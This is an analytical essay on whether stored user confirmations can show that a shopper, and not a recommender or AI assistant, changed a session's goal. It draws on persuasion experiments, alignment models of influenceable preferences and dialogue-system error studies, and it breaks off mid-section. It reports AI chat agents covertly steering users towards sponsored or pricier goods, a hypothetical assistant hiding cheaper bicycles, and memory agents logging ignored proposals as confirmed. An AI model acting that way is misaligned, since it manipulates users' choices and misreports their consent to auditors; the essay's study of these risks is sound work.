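# Confirmation logs as evidence of whether a user or a recommender changed the goal of a session

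## What confirmation logs are and why an auditor would want them

A confirmation log is a stored record of each time a user stated, restated or approved a goal during a session, along with the context. The session may be a web search, a conversation with a shopping assistant or an hour on a video feed. In each case, the system guesses what the user wants, and the guess changes as the session goes on. Many systems now check the guess by asking the user. If they keep the answers, someone can later try to work out why a session that began with one goal ended with another. An auditor is anyone whose job is to do that from the records, such as an examiner at a regulator or a reviewer inside the company who did not build the system.

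### How a session produces a goal

A session usually starts with an incomplete request. The system shows some results. The user opens a few, ignores most, and perhaps adds a condition or complains about the price. The system then revises its guess about what the user wants and uses it to pick the next results. A system that chooses and orders items in this way is a recommender, whether it appears as a ranked page, a feed or a chat. After a dozen rounds, neither the user nor the recommender may have ever written down the working goal in full.

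In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) measured how widely a request can spread over a conversation, using keyword rules to find nine kinds of detail, such as a budget, a location or a comparison, in 670 English-language commercial conversations with AI assistants. In 50.3% of the conversations, at least one kind of detail appeared earlier but not in the user's final message. In 17.9%, the final message introduced a kind that had not come up before. Tannenbaum gives the invented example of a shopper who asks for a light travel laptop, then adds a $900 ceiling, then writes "Not that one. Which is better?" The ceiling presumably still applies, though the shopper has not repeated it. In a longer session, it might have stopped applying without anyone saying so, and the last message would look the same.

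Systems fill such gaps with clarifying questions, which are meant to find out more about what the user wants. *When and How to Ask* (Xia, Zhang and Wang, 2026) separates questions about attributes ("What kind of films do you like?") from questions that ask the user to choose between particular items. In its survey of 328 people, respondents preferred attribute questions while a need was vague and item questions once it had become concrete. Asking also seems to improve results. In a Visa test of 22 AI models on shopping tasks, described in The Paypers' *Visa launches benchmark for AI shopping agents*, the five models that uncovered the most hidden requirements passed 70.2% of the time, and the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. But an item question also limits the user's options, since a shopper asked to choose between two e-bikes can't choose an ordinary bicycle within that question.

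The answers that matter most to an auditor are restatements and approvals. A restatement is the user's own wording of what they now want, such as "Forget second-hand, I'd like something electric." An approval is the user's "yes" to a wording of the goal that the system proposed. Both belong in a confirmation log, but an approval contains only one word from the user.

An engagement objective is a training or ranking target built from clicks, time spent, purchases or return visits. For example, according to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a late stage of the process behind Instagram's Explore page ranks candidate posts by how likely the user is to engage with them, such as by liking or saving them. Such a target often agrees with what the user wants, but nothing in its definition requires it to.

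### The bicycle session

Suppose a user asks a shopping assistant for a used commuter bicycle under £300. Twenty minutes later the assistant asks, "So you're now looking for an e-bike that you can pay for in instalments?" The user answers "Yes" and buys one for £1,400.

On the innocent reading, the user learned that the used bicycles under £300 were the wrong size or needed new wheels. The user then remembered the hill on the way to work, looked at an e-bike out of curiosity, compared the monthly payment with the cost of a bus pass and decided that the original plan was a false economy. The assistant noticed the change and checked with the user before going on. This would be a goal revision, meaning a change of goal that the user made for their own reasons, including reasons learned from honest results.

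Such a session is normal. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) presents the company's shopping features as useful for people who are still deciding what to buy, and these people change their minds. An assistant that held every shopper to the first sentence they typed would serve shoppers badly.

On the suspicious reading, the assistant earned more from e-bikes sold on credit, or had learned that sessions with e-bikes in them more often ended in a purchase. It put the shabbiest used bicycles first and left the good ones at £280 off the list. It described the e-bikes warmly and quoted their prices by the month. By the time it asked its question, the user had spent twenty minutes browsing a selection with hardly any used bicycles. This would be recommender drift, which is a change in the session's apparent goal caused by the system's selection, ordering or persuasion rather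 than by reasons the user would accept if they saw the process. Separating good reasons from bad ones here requires more careful tests than these two stories provide.

Experiments with real products make it hard to dismiss the suspicion that a recommender changed the user's goal. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 readers each choose an e-book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When an ordinary search page placed the sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of readers chose one. When a chat agent placed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers told the agent to persuade, the figure rose to 61.2%, and only 22.3% of the readers in that group reported noticing any bias. An auditor who knew only the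 order in which the books appeared would have missed the persuasion that caused most of the increase.

Zac and Gal found a smaller effect in an experiment more like the bicycle example. They gave 265 people €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. People who shopped with a chatbot spent more than people who searched, and the difference averaged over a euro when the researchers had told the chatbot to steer shoppers towards more expensive products. The products they bought had no better Amazon ratings. The chatbot suggested that one shopper looking for a black T-shirt "invest just a bit more" in something that would last, which could be good advice but could equally be the first step in moving a shopper from £300 towards £1,400.

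Neither experiment goes as far as the bicycle session, though. The book buyers moved from one title to another, and the clothes buyers stayed within their €15. These results show that a conversational system can shift a choice without most people noticing, but not that it can lead someone to spend more than four times the limit they set themselves and go into debt.

### Why clicks cannot settle it

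An auditor would naturally look first at the click record, which nearly every system keeps. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) points out that search engines have long used clicks as indicators of intent. Clicks are implicit feedback, meaning behaviour from which a system infers what people like, and they require no extra effort from the user. They are also one-sided, because systems typically read implicit feedback as a sign of liking and have no button for users to report that they have given up on a goal, such as finding a decent used bicycle.

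A more serious problem is that the system chose what the user could click. Suppose the assistant showed twenty e-bikes and two used bicycles, and the user opened five of the e-bikes and one of the used bicycles. E-bikes received five of the six clicks, about 83%, which suggests that the user's goal changed. But the user opened only 25% of the e-bikes shown, compared with 50% of the used bicycles, which suggests the opposite. Calculating these rates requires a record of everything displayed. Even then, the rates are not reliable evidence, because the assistant also decided which two used bicycles to show and where to put them.

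Clicks can measure an item's appeal when chance decides what people see. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, use an archive of tests in which the news site Upworthy randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. In one pair, 1.20% of readers clicked on the first headline and 0.27% on the second. Since the article and the picture were the same, the headline is the natural explanation for the difference. Jung and An also use ordinary records of news and video viewing, and they warn that these mix the item's appeal with the recommender's decision to show it. The bicycle session has the same problem, because the bicycles were not shown at random.

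Recommender researchers call this algorithmic confounding, meaning that a system's earlier recommendations have already shaped the behaviour it records. In the simulations in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), it made users' behaviour more alike without making them correspondingly better off. The simulated users are very different from a person buying transport, but the loop is the same. The assistant shows e-bikes, the user clicks on them because they are there, and the assistant shows more because of those clicks.

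Not every change of goal comes from the recommender. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) matched 17,232 clicks on news articles against the recommendation lists that a system had logged. Only 14.37% of the clicks matched an article in those lists, even with six months of lists to search. Most came through headlines, category pages, the home page and other routes. Our cyclist, similarly, may have read about e-bikes in another tab or talked to a colleague who owns one, and a shopping assistant's records would show neither.

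Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that when a system learns from its users repeatedly, it becomes hard to tell whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that serve its objective. One of their suggestions is that a recommender should tell users what preferences it has inferred and let them disagree. For example, if it has inferred from someone's viewing that they like 1970s musicals, it could ask them whether that is right. This exchange is more or less a confirmation, and storing the reply would produce an entry in a confirmation log.

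A full transcript would help an auditor more than clicks, but transcripts often end before the user says what they decided. In a second study, *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026) examined 67 episodes in which people sought an AI assistant's help with a purchase. The assistant offered options or places to buy in 52 of them. Only 18 contained any later message from the user about the same purchase, and no user said that they had bought the item, would buy it or had dropped the idea. The sample is small, leans heavily towards hotels and relies on labels from a single AI model, so the proportions are only rough. Tannenbaum's distinction between advice, a recorded decision and persuasion, meaning a change that would not have happened without the assistant, is more useful. A confirmation log supplies the recorded decision that ordinary transcripts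 often lack, but the auditor of the bicycle session is looking for evidence of persuasion.

### Where such records arise in late 2026

Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, acts on goals that customers state. As of late October 2026, customers can tell it to buy a pair of headphones once they are 30% off, and it will complete the purchase with their default payment method. According to Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping*, customers can review and manage their conversations on a history page, so the raw material for a log already exists, although an auditor would have to extract the changes of goal from it. The auditor would also have to know who started each conversation, because a session that seems to begin with the user's question may have begun with an advertisement. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) describes sponsored prompts, which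 appear in shopping results and on product pages and open a conversation with the assistant when a shopper taps them.

OpenAI has moved from asking shoppers what they want toward inferring it. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a feature that asked about budget, the recipient and the features that mattered, and let users mark products "More like this" or "Not interested". By the end of October 2026, the company's help page, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, said that ChatGPT infers what the shopper wants from the query and saved context, and that the shopper can correct it. In the page's example, ChatGPT may leave out clown costumes for a dog owner who once expressed a dislike of clowns. The owner might have been open to them, but there is nothing to log unless the owner objects.

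OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe two other relevant features. Since 29 September 2026, some subscribers have been able to create "dots", agents that work towards a goal within limits the user sets and can bring results back for review. Since 9 October, the company's coding tool, Codex, has offered some users a prediction of their own next message, which they can accept with one key and then edit or send. This feature is for programmers, but a shopping assistant could easily offer something similar, and a poorly designed log would then record the system's wording as the user's restatement.

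Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a feature that lets users type in the topics they want to see more or less of. Since June 2026, the feature has covered the main feed, Reels and Explore. It also shows each user an AI-generated summary of their supposed interests. A typed topic is a restatement, but a summary that the user looks at and leaves unchanged is harder to classify, and counting it as an approval would be generous.

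Meta's agent Muse is the closest match to the bicycle example. For Reuters' *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), reporters gave Muse $200 in November to buy presents for five invented relatives. Muse asked about the recipients and the budget, and it sought approval before paying. It set a $60 limit for athletic shoes and suggested only Skechers. It suggested Nike and Adidas after Reuters prompted it to raise the limit, although both brands sell plenty of shoes for less than $60, and it eventually bought a pair of Nikes for $68. Poor search may fully explain this, since several retailers block Muse from scanning their sites. Still, a log of that session could show that the user raised the limit and then approved the purchase, without showing that cheaper Nikes had been available.

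The log of the bicycle session would be just as orderly, with a request, a question, a yes and a sale. The auditor needs to determine whether the user revised the goal or the recommender shifted it, and how strongly that "Yes" supports either answer.

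## How a revised goal differs from a goal the system shifted

The visible events in the bicycle session fit both goal revision and recommender drift. It is goal revision if the goal changed for the user's own reasons, and recommender drift if it changed through influence that the user would not accept if they saw how it worked.

Neither definition depends on whether the system contributed to the change, because it nearly always does, or on whether the new goal is a good one. People often revise their goals foolishly, and a recommender built to sell on credit could still push someone into a purchase that suits them.

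### Hard cases for the definitions

If the user looks through honest results, finds that every bicycle under £300 has a cracked frame or worn-out brakes, and raises the limit, the user has revised the goal. This is hardly even a change of mind, since the user wanted a safe way to get to work all along. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes psychological research in which people keep a goal but change the means of reaching it. Similarly, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) think it strange to speak of a changed preference when only the person's beliefs about the world have changed.

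But a system can tamper with beliefs too. If the assistant left the good £280 bicycles off the list, the user would still conclude that £300 buys nothing safe, and might type the same restatement. The conclusion would be false, and the change would be drift even though the assistant had not altered the user's tastes. Carroll and colleagues mention the option of judging a system's actions by what the person would think of them with correct beliefs. An auditor can often do this here, because whether the shop had safe bicycles under £300 that day is a matter of fact.

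A newly discovered taste is harder to classify. Suppose the assistant included one e-bike among ten honest results, and the user, who had never considered one, was delighted by it. Without the recommendation, the user would have bought a used bicycle, so the recommendation caused the change. Ashton and Franklin point out that people sometimes welcome such changes, and conclude that causal analysis alone cannot separate the welcome ones from manipulation. If the assistant included the e-bike because people with hilly commutes tend to like them, most users would be happy to learn that, and the change is a revision. If it included the e-bike because the shop earns more on them, some users would not mind, since shops have always displayed profitable goods prominently, and others would feel tricked. The same process could then count as revision for one user and drift for another, which is probably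 right, though inconvenient for an auditor.

Suppose the assistant suggests an e-bike six times, and the user declines five times and then gives in. A sixth suggestion that mentioned a price cut would have given the user a new reason. If it only repeated the first, the user has no reason except that the assistant kept asking, and few people would accept that as grounds for spending £1,400. In that case the change is drift, unless the user had asked the assistant to keep repeating the suggestion.

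Later regret does not turn a revision into drift. Someone might choose an e-bike after a fair comparison and regret it when a thief takes it or their employer closes the office. That regret is about how things turned out. The complaint "I'd never have wanted this if I had seen the £280 ones" is about how the want arose, and it should interest an auditor much more.

The most awkward case is a change that the user later welcomes. Suppose the assistant hides the good used bicycles and promotes the monthly payments on a new one, and a year later the user rides everywhere and loves the bicycle. The user's satisfaction is no better evidence of how the goal changed than regret would be. Anyone who says that no harm was done is letting the user's later self judge the change.

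### Whether the earlier or the later self should decide

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with Alice, a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. In a darker version, developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

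The assistant has failed Alice by her earlier standards but done well by her later ones. Her earlier standards have an unusually strong claim to be the ones that count, though, because she gave instructions for what to do if she changed her mind. The bicycle user set a price limit but never asked the assistant to hold them to it. An auditor who treated every opening request like Alice's would find far too much drift.

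To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues use a model they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a standard model of a system that acts step by step. It contains the possible situations, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The dynamic version adds a set of possible states of mind for the person. A state of mind, written θ, includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges the system's actions, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. An action can now change the person's state of mind as well as the situation. For example, showing a screen of e-bikes changes what the user is looking at and may change how much the user wants one.

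Many ways of scoring a whole session then have the form

U = Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the system's action, sₜ₊₁ is the situation that follows, and Σ means adding up the steps. The formula is incomplete until someone decides which θ to use.

Whether one session is better than another can depend on which of the user's selves does the scoring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a session has ten screens, and that the user's original self scores a screen of used bicycles at 1 and a screen of e-bikes at −2. Seeing one screen of e-bikes turns the user into a new self, who scores e-bikes at 3. Ten screens of used bicycles leave the user unchanged and total 10. Ten screens of e-bikes total −20 if the original self scores them all, 25 if the self who sees each screen scores it (−2, then nine 3s), and 30 if the final self scores them all. Carroll and colleagues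 call a case normatively ambiguous when no way of behaving is best for every state of mind the person could reach.

They compare eight notions of alignment, meaning eight answers to the question of whose scores a system should serve.

| Notion | Whose scores count | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each step, the self of that moment | Often rewards a system for changing the person |
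| Final reward | The self at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Can lock people into their first preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving on those selves, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self of the moment, but the system must leave the person's development as it would have been without it | May permit little beyond doing nothing |
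| Myopic reward | The self of the moment, one step at a time | Makes the system less capable, and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One self, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become: none may do worse than with no system at all | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

All eight notions have flaws. Some permit influence that people would object to, and others are so restrictive that the system is barely useful. Even serving the initial self does not reliably prevent influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant that serves this ambition turns him into a poet who hates being one. The cases are small and invented, so they show that each notion can fail but not how often it would fail with real shoppers.

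Carroll and colleagues show that two cases of AI influence have the same mathematical structure. In the first, Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once it has nudged her and she has some energy, she wants the nudges. In the second, a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who then wants more conspiracy theories. Many people would approve of the trainer and be appalled by the other system. Yet a confirmation log that held only the earlier preference, the system's action, the later preference and the user's approval would have the same form in both cases. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to know something about how the influence worked.

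### Whether the person would accept the process

The philosopher John Christman argues in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that a person is not autonomous with respect to a trait or desire if learning how it developed would make them disavow it. His example is a revolutionary who is devoted to a cause only because of being kidnapped and tortured, and who has suppressed the memory. If remembering would make the revolutionary reject the cause, the devotion is not autonomous.

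The test is how users would react if they read an honest account of how their desire arose. They need not actually look into that history, but being able to do so isn't enough. A shopping assistant would not pass merely because it offered a "Why am I seeing this?" link that nobody opened.

Christman also separates disliking the process from disavowing the result. Someone can think their upbringing was too strict and still accept the person it made them. An earlier version of the test, in Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), depended instead on whether the person resisted the development of the desire, or would have resisted it if they had been paying attention (quoted in Mele, *History and Personal Autonomy*, 1993).

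The two versions can give different results for the bicycle session. Suppose the user would have protested on discovering that the assistant was hiding the £280 bicycles, but would have wanted the e-bike anyway because of the hill. The desire for the e-bike then fails the earlier version but passes the later one. Both results are useful to an auditor, because the e-bike may really be what the user wants, for a reason they accept, while the assistant's conduct still deserves a complaint.

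Christman was writing about convictions and character, where to "disavow" something means to feel alienated from part of oneself and want to be rid of it. Hardly anyone will feel that way about an e-bike, so an auditor needs a less demanding test, such as whether the user, shown the real process before paying, would have gone back to the used bicycles.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes a more basic objection, that manipulation may taint people's reflections on their desires as much as the desires themselves. Checking those reflections by further reflection leads to an infinite regress. Christman answers that the reflection must itself be free of distorting factors, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that prevents people from considering alternatives. That condition is hard to check in someone who has been in a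 cult, but most people will still be able to think for themselves after twenty minutes with a shopping assistant.

The timing of the question may be a bigger problem than brainwashing. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that after people make a choice, they often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially when their original preferences were weak. A user who has already paid £1,400 also has a motive to forgive the process. Asking the user before the payment should produce a more useful answer.

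### Preferences about how preferences change

Ashton and Franklin argue that any solution to manipulation by recommenders must account for meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a kind of film and wish they didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. People also care about what changes their tastes. They generally approve of changes that come from learning or experience they have chosen, and disapprove of changes that someone else engineers without their permission.

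This helps with the hard cases. A user who tells the assistant "Surprise me" has invited new tastes, and one who says "Keep nagging me until I give up the car" has invited repetition. *Autonomy and Personal History* argues more generally that for any process that seems to undermine autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants it. Alice's original request also expressed a meta-preference, since it was about what should happen when she wanted something else.

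Ashton and Franklin suggest asking users for consent before a recommendation changes them. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch it. A shopping assistant might say, "People who start looking at e-bikes often end up spending more than £1,000. Do you want to see some?" The user would answer before seeing any e-bikes, so seeing them could not have produced the approval. However, an honest warning would require evidence of how the system's recommendations affect people.

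Meta-preferences are supposed to be more stable than ordinary ones. A fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could try to shift meta-preferences too, and they leave open how easy that would be. Their claim that learning meta-preferences is the only way to separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones seems too strong. An auditor who finds that an assistant hid the good £280 bicycles can call the change drift without studying the user's attitude to self-development. Meta-preferences matter most where the assistant presented results honestly and people could reasonably disagree about the influence, as when a user develops a new taste.

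Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express a preference about influence only indirectly, through scores for the system's actions. They suggest that letting people score the changes in themselves might better capture which influence is legitimate.

### Why a later yes cannot certify the influence before it

When the user says yes to the assistant's question about an e-bike, an auditor can ask two questions about the answer. The match question is whether the logged wording fits what the user wants now. The origin question is whether the user came to want it through their own revision or through the system's influence. The following argument explains why an answer to the match question does not answer the origin question, though it is easily mistaken for one.

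1. Influence on a goal succeeds when it changes what the user wants.
2. A sincere user says yes to a wording that fits what they want at that moment.
3. So a user whom the assistant has successfully steered towards e-bikes will sincerely say yes when it asks whether they want one.
4. A user who came to want an e-bike for their own reasons will also say yes.
5. An answer can certify where a want came from only if a different origin would have led to a different answer.
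6. So the yes cannot certify that the influence was legitimate.

Nothing in the argument requires the user to be careless, tired or dishonest. It works best when the user means every word.

Asking the user to confirm a goal again doesn't help show whether the user or the system changed it. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that periodically relearns what a person wants, and observe that someone already under its influence may simply express the same preference again. Consistency among the later entries in a log isn't reassuring either. *Autonomy and Personal History* argues that manipulative conditioning can give a person a perfectly coherent set of desires, and even a coherent life.

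Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, reached a similar conclusion about paternalism, which means overriding people's wishes for their own good. Rawls imagines two rational people with different religious or philosophical beliefs, and a psychological process that would convert each to the other's view against their will. Both would eventually accept their new beliefs in good conscience. Rawls holds that it would still be wrong to convert them, and that we may not attack people's convictions by any means that "offer the prospect of securing consent later on". If later consent were enough, it would justify converting each person to the view the other had been made to give up. Buying a bicycle is a much smaller matter, and a shopper can close the app. The reasoning about consent still applies, but an auditor shouldn't treat the two cases as equally serious.

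The argument is weakest where influence is incomplete. Even in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which a chat agent tried to persuade people, nearly 39% of the readers did not choose a sponsored book. A user who is only partly persuaded may answer "No, I still want a used one", and an auditor could learn a good deal from that answer. Premise 5 also concerns certification, which is a high standard, and a yes that doesn't meet it might still count as weak evidence.

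One objection is that this argument would hold people to their first request. If approval given after exposure to the system never counts, a user who has learned that £300 buys nothing safe can never get the assistant to raise the limit. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on what a man called Charlie wanted at the outset. If Charlie at first endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot might keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. A workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

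The first request isn't free of influence either. A session may begin with a sponsored prompt, and Kanwal and Tran point out that asking people what they want helps form the preference they report. In an experiment they cite, people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when its results were described as survival rates rather than death rates, although the probabilities were identical. An auditor who treated the first line of a log as the user's true goal would often be favouring whichever influence came first.

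The reply refutes a rule that systems should ignore later approvals, but the argument doesn't depend on that rule. The assistant should usually treat the user's yes as permission to act, because it is the user's money and the user may well have good reasons. The auditor can agree and still not treat the yes as evidence of where those reasons came from.

Some later approvals can also be better evidence of who changed the goal than a bare yes. Suppose that, before payment, the assistant showed the user the £280 bicycles it had left out, disclosed that it earned more on e-bikes, and asked again. A user who wanted the e-bike only because the alternatives looked hopeless might now say no, while a user who wanted it because of the hill would probably say yes. Because their answers would tend to differ, a yes would be some evidence that the user changed the goal. It wouldn't be proof, because a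 user who had spent twenty minutes looking at e-bikes might find even a good used bicycle dull.

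## How much a recorded yes proves

A recorded yes can be evidence of what the user now wants and that the user changed the goal, though it doesn't prove who made the change. Experiments with telephone systems and chatbots give rough figures for how strongly a yes indicates that the recorded goal matches what the user wants. To judge how strongly it indicates that the user, rather than the recommender, changed the goal, the auditor has to reason from assumptions.

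### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Meester and Slooten, in *Probability and Forensic Evidence*, write it as

P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

where E is the evidence, H₁ and H₂ are the hypotheses, and P(E | H₁) is the probability of seeing E if H₁ is true. Multiplying the odds on H₁ before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. If an auditor thought H₁ twice as probable as H₂, and then found evidence with a ratio of 10, the odds would become 20 to 1, or about 95%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, and a ratio below 1 favours H₂.

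According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, likelihood ratios are now a common measure of how relevant a piece of evidence is at trial, though many legal theorists and philosophers have criticised the wider attempt to bring probability theory into court. An auditor can benefit from likelihood ratios without settling that dispute, because using one requires naming the rival hypothesis. For the match question, the two hypotheses are that the logged wording fits what the user wants now and that it doesn't, while for the origin question they are that the user revised the goal and that the system shifted it. A single yes therefore has a separate likelihood ratio for each question, and the two can be very different.

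Forensic scientists face a similar problem. They may be almost certain whose DNA is on a necklace but know very little about how it got there.

### Four kinds of response

A confirmation log can contain four kinds of response. Their strength as evidence on the match question depends mainly on how much the user had to contribute.

An unprompted restatement of the goal is usually the strongest evidence. If a user types "Forget second-hand, I'd like something electric" without being asked, it is hard to think of a reason other than wanting something electric. An answer to an open question, such as "What are you looking for now?", is a little weaker. The user still chooses the words, but someone who was only browsing may make up a goal in order to answer. A yes to the assistant's wording is weaker still, because the user supplies only the agreement and may be agreeing only to the part they noticed.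 Failure to object is the weakest. If the assistant writes "Here are some more e-bikes" and the user doesn't object, they may agree, may not have read the message, or may have left.

This ranking applies to responses with the same content. A yes to "an e-bike for £1,400, paid in instalments" may be better evidence about the price and the debt than "something electric", which mentions neither.

Clark and Schaefer, in *Contributing to Discourse*, propose a comparable scale for how listeners show that they have understood a speaker. From weakest to strongest, a listener can keep paying attention, start a relevant next turn, acknowledge what the speaker said, demonstrate understanding, or display it by repeating the speaker's words. Ranking repetition highest is doubtful, since anyone can repeat words without understanding them, and a paraphrase is harder to fake. The scale also concerns what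 a listener has understood, not what a shopper wants. But the doubt about repetition applies to logs too, because a user who accepts a predicted message, as some Codex users can, has only repeated the software's words.

In ordinary chats, people seldom give an explicit yes. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 395 proposals that AI assistants had made in real conversations about how to proceed. Users explicitly accepted 7% of them and accepted another 2% within stated limits. They went along with 41% without saying that they agreed, revised 22% and rejected 4%. They neither acknowledged nor built on the remaining 24%. AI models classified the responses, and proposals about how to proceed differ somewhat from proposals about what to buy. Even so, an auditor who extracts a log from natural conversation should expect most responses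 to be weaker than an explicit yes.

Software can then record a weak response as a stronger one. Chen and colleagues fed constructed conversation histories to two personal agents with long-term memories. In some of these histories, the assistant proposed a standing arrangement and the user moved on without answering. When the agents stored an ignored proposal, they recorded it as a fact about the user or as something the user had confirmed 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the agent and the underlying model. An auditor who read only those memories would conclude that the user had approved the proposals.

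### What telephone callers did when the system was wrong

The clearest figures on how much a yes proves come from old telephone systems, which misheard people so often that they had to keep checking. Bohus (2007), in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, analysed 449 sessions with RoomLine, a system for booking conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. The 46 participants each tried up to ten bookings, presented as pictures so that the instructions wouldn't influence how people phrased their requests.

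RoomLine checked its guesses in two main ways. In an explicit confirmation, it asked a question such as "Did you say 10 a.m.?" In an implicit confirmation, it included its guess in the next question, as in "starting at 2 p.m. ... until what time?" Bohus later used transcripts of the calls to establish which guesses were right, and so how people responded to right and wrong ones.

*Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) earlier did the same with 120 dialogues between 20 people and two Dutch train timetable systems. The table gives the main results of both studies, with the likelihood ratio each implies on the match question.

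| What the caller did | When the system was right | When it was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said yes to an explicit confirmation (RoomLine) | 94% | 1% | about 94 |
| Said yes to an explicit confirmation (Dutch systems) | 92.8% | 6.1% | about 15 |
| Did not correct an explicit confirmation (RoomLine) | 100% | 10.4% | about 10 |
| Said yes after an implicit confirmation (RoomLine) | 30% | 6% | about 5 |
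| Did not correct an implicit confirmation (RoomLine) | 99.6% | 51.5% | about 2 |

A yes to an explicit confirmation is strong evidence of a match. Callers also usually objected to wrong guesses, though not always by saying no. When RoomLine explicitly asked callers to confirm a wrong value, they said no 72% of the time and something else 27% of the time, usually the correct value. The Dutch figures were 57% and 37%.

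The ratio of 94 is very imprecise because it depends on about three yeses, 1% of the answers to RoomLine's 279 wrong explicit confirmations. Bohus gives rounded percentages, so the true count could also be two or four, which would make the ratio about 131 or 66. Even if the count is exactly three, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.2% to 3.1%, which would put the ratio anywhere from 30 to more than 400. That range is still too narrow, because the answers came from only 46 people, and one person's answers tend to be similar.

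The Dutch ratio has a different problem, which is that it leaves out the cases an auditor most needs to know about. Before counting, Krahmer and colleagues set aside 44 of their 487 exchanges as outliers, including all those in which the user had accepted a wrong result, by accident or on purpose. The yeses that remained were answers such as "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel", which approved part of the wording and corrected the rest. The ratio's 6.1% represents about seven answers out of 116, so if all 44 outliers had been users saying yes to wrong explicit confirmations, the ratio would fall to about 3. It can't be that low, since the outliers also included interruptions and unrelated questions, but 15 isn't a safe lower limit.

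Failure to object was much weaker evidence than a yes. RoomLine's callers left 118 of 229 wrong implicit confirmations uncorrected in their next turn, compared with 29 of 279 wrong explicit ones. When the system mentioned a wrong detail in passing, as in "I found 3 rooms Monday between 2 and 4 p.m.", they left 319 of 457 uncorrected. Callers were about 1.4 times as likely to leave such a detail uncorrected when it was right as when it was wrong.

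Carelessness doesn't fully explain this silence. Callers had to fix 61 of the 118 errors to complete the booking, and they eventually tried to fix 47 of those, but only 2 of the other 57. If RoomLine wrongly recorded that a caller wanted a whiteboard but still offered a room at the right time, the caller had no reason to object. Clark and Brennan (1991) offer a general explanation in *Grounding in Communication*: people in conversation seek only as much mutual understanding as is "sufficient for current purposes".

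The Dutch callers tried to correct 92% of the wrong implicit confirmations that drew a reply, though this figure is also inflated because it excludes errors that callers accepted. They may have corrected so many because a wrong station makes a timetable query useless. So silence is stronger evidence of agreement when an error would matter more to the user. In the bicycle session, the user has lost nothing yet when the heading changes to "E-bikes", so silence then is weaker evidence that they want the e-bike than silence when a payment page shows £1,400.

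These figures apply only partly to shopping. Bohus and Krahmer's teams told people what to ask for, so the callers knew the right answer throughout, whereas shoppers are often still deciding what they want. The errors were also misrecognitions and assumptions, such as that the caller wanted to travel today, and these don't make the wrong option more attractive. An assistant that has praised e-bikes for twenty minutes may well have made them more attractive, so the ratio of 94 doesn't show how often people resist persuasion.

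### How people answer clarifying questions in text

Studies of text systems suggest that a typed or tapped yes is often weaker evidence than the telephone figures imply. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) asked people to find a particular product in an online catalogue. Participants read the product's description, which then disappeared, and answered "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure" to questions about whether some feature was relevant to the product.

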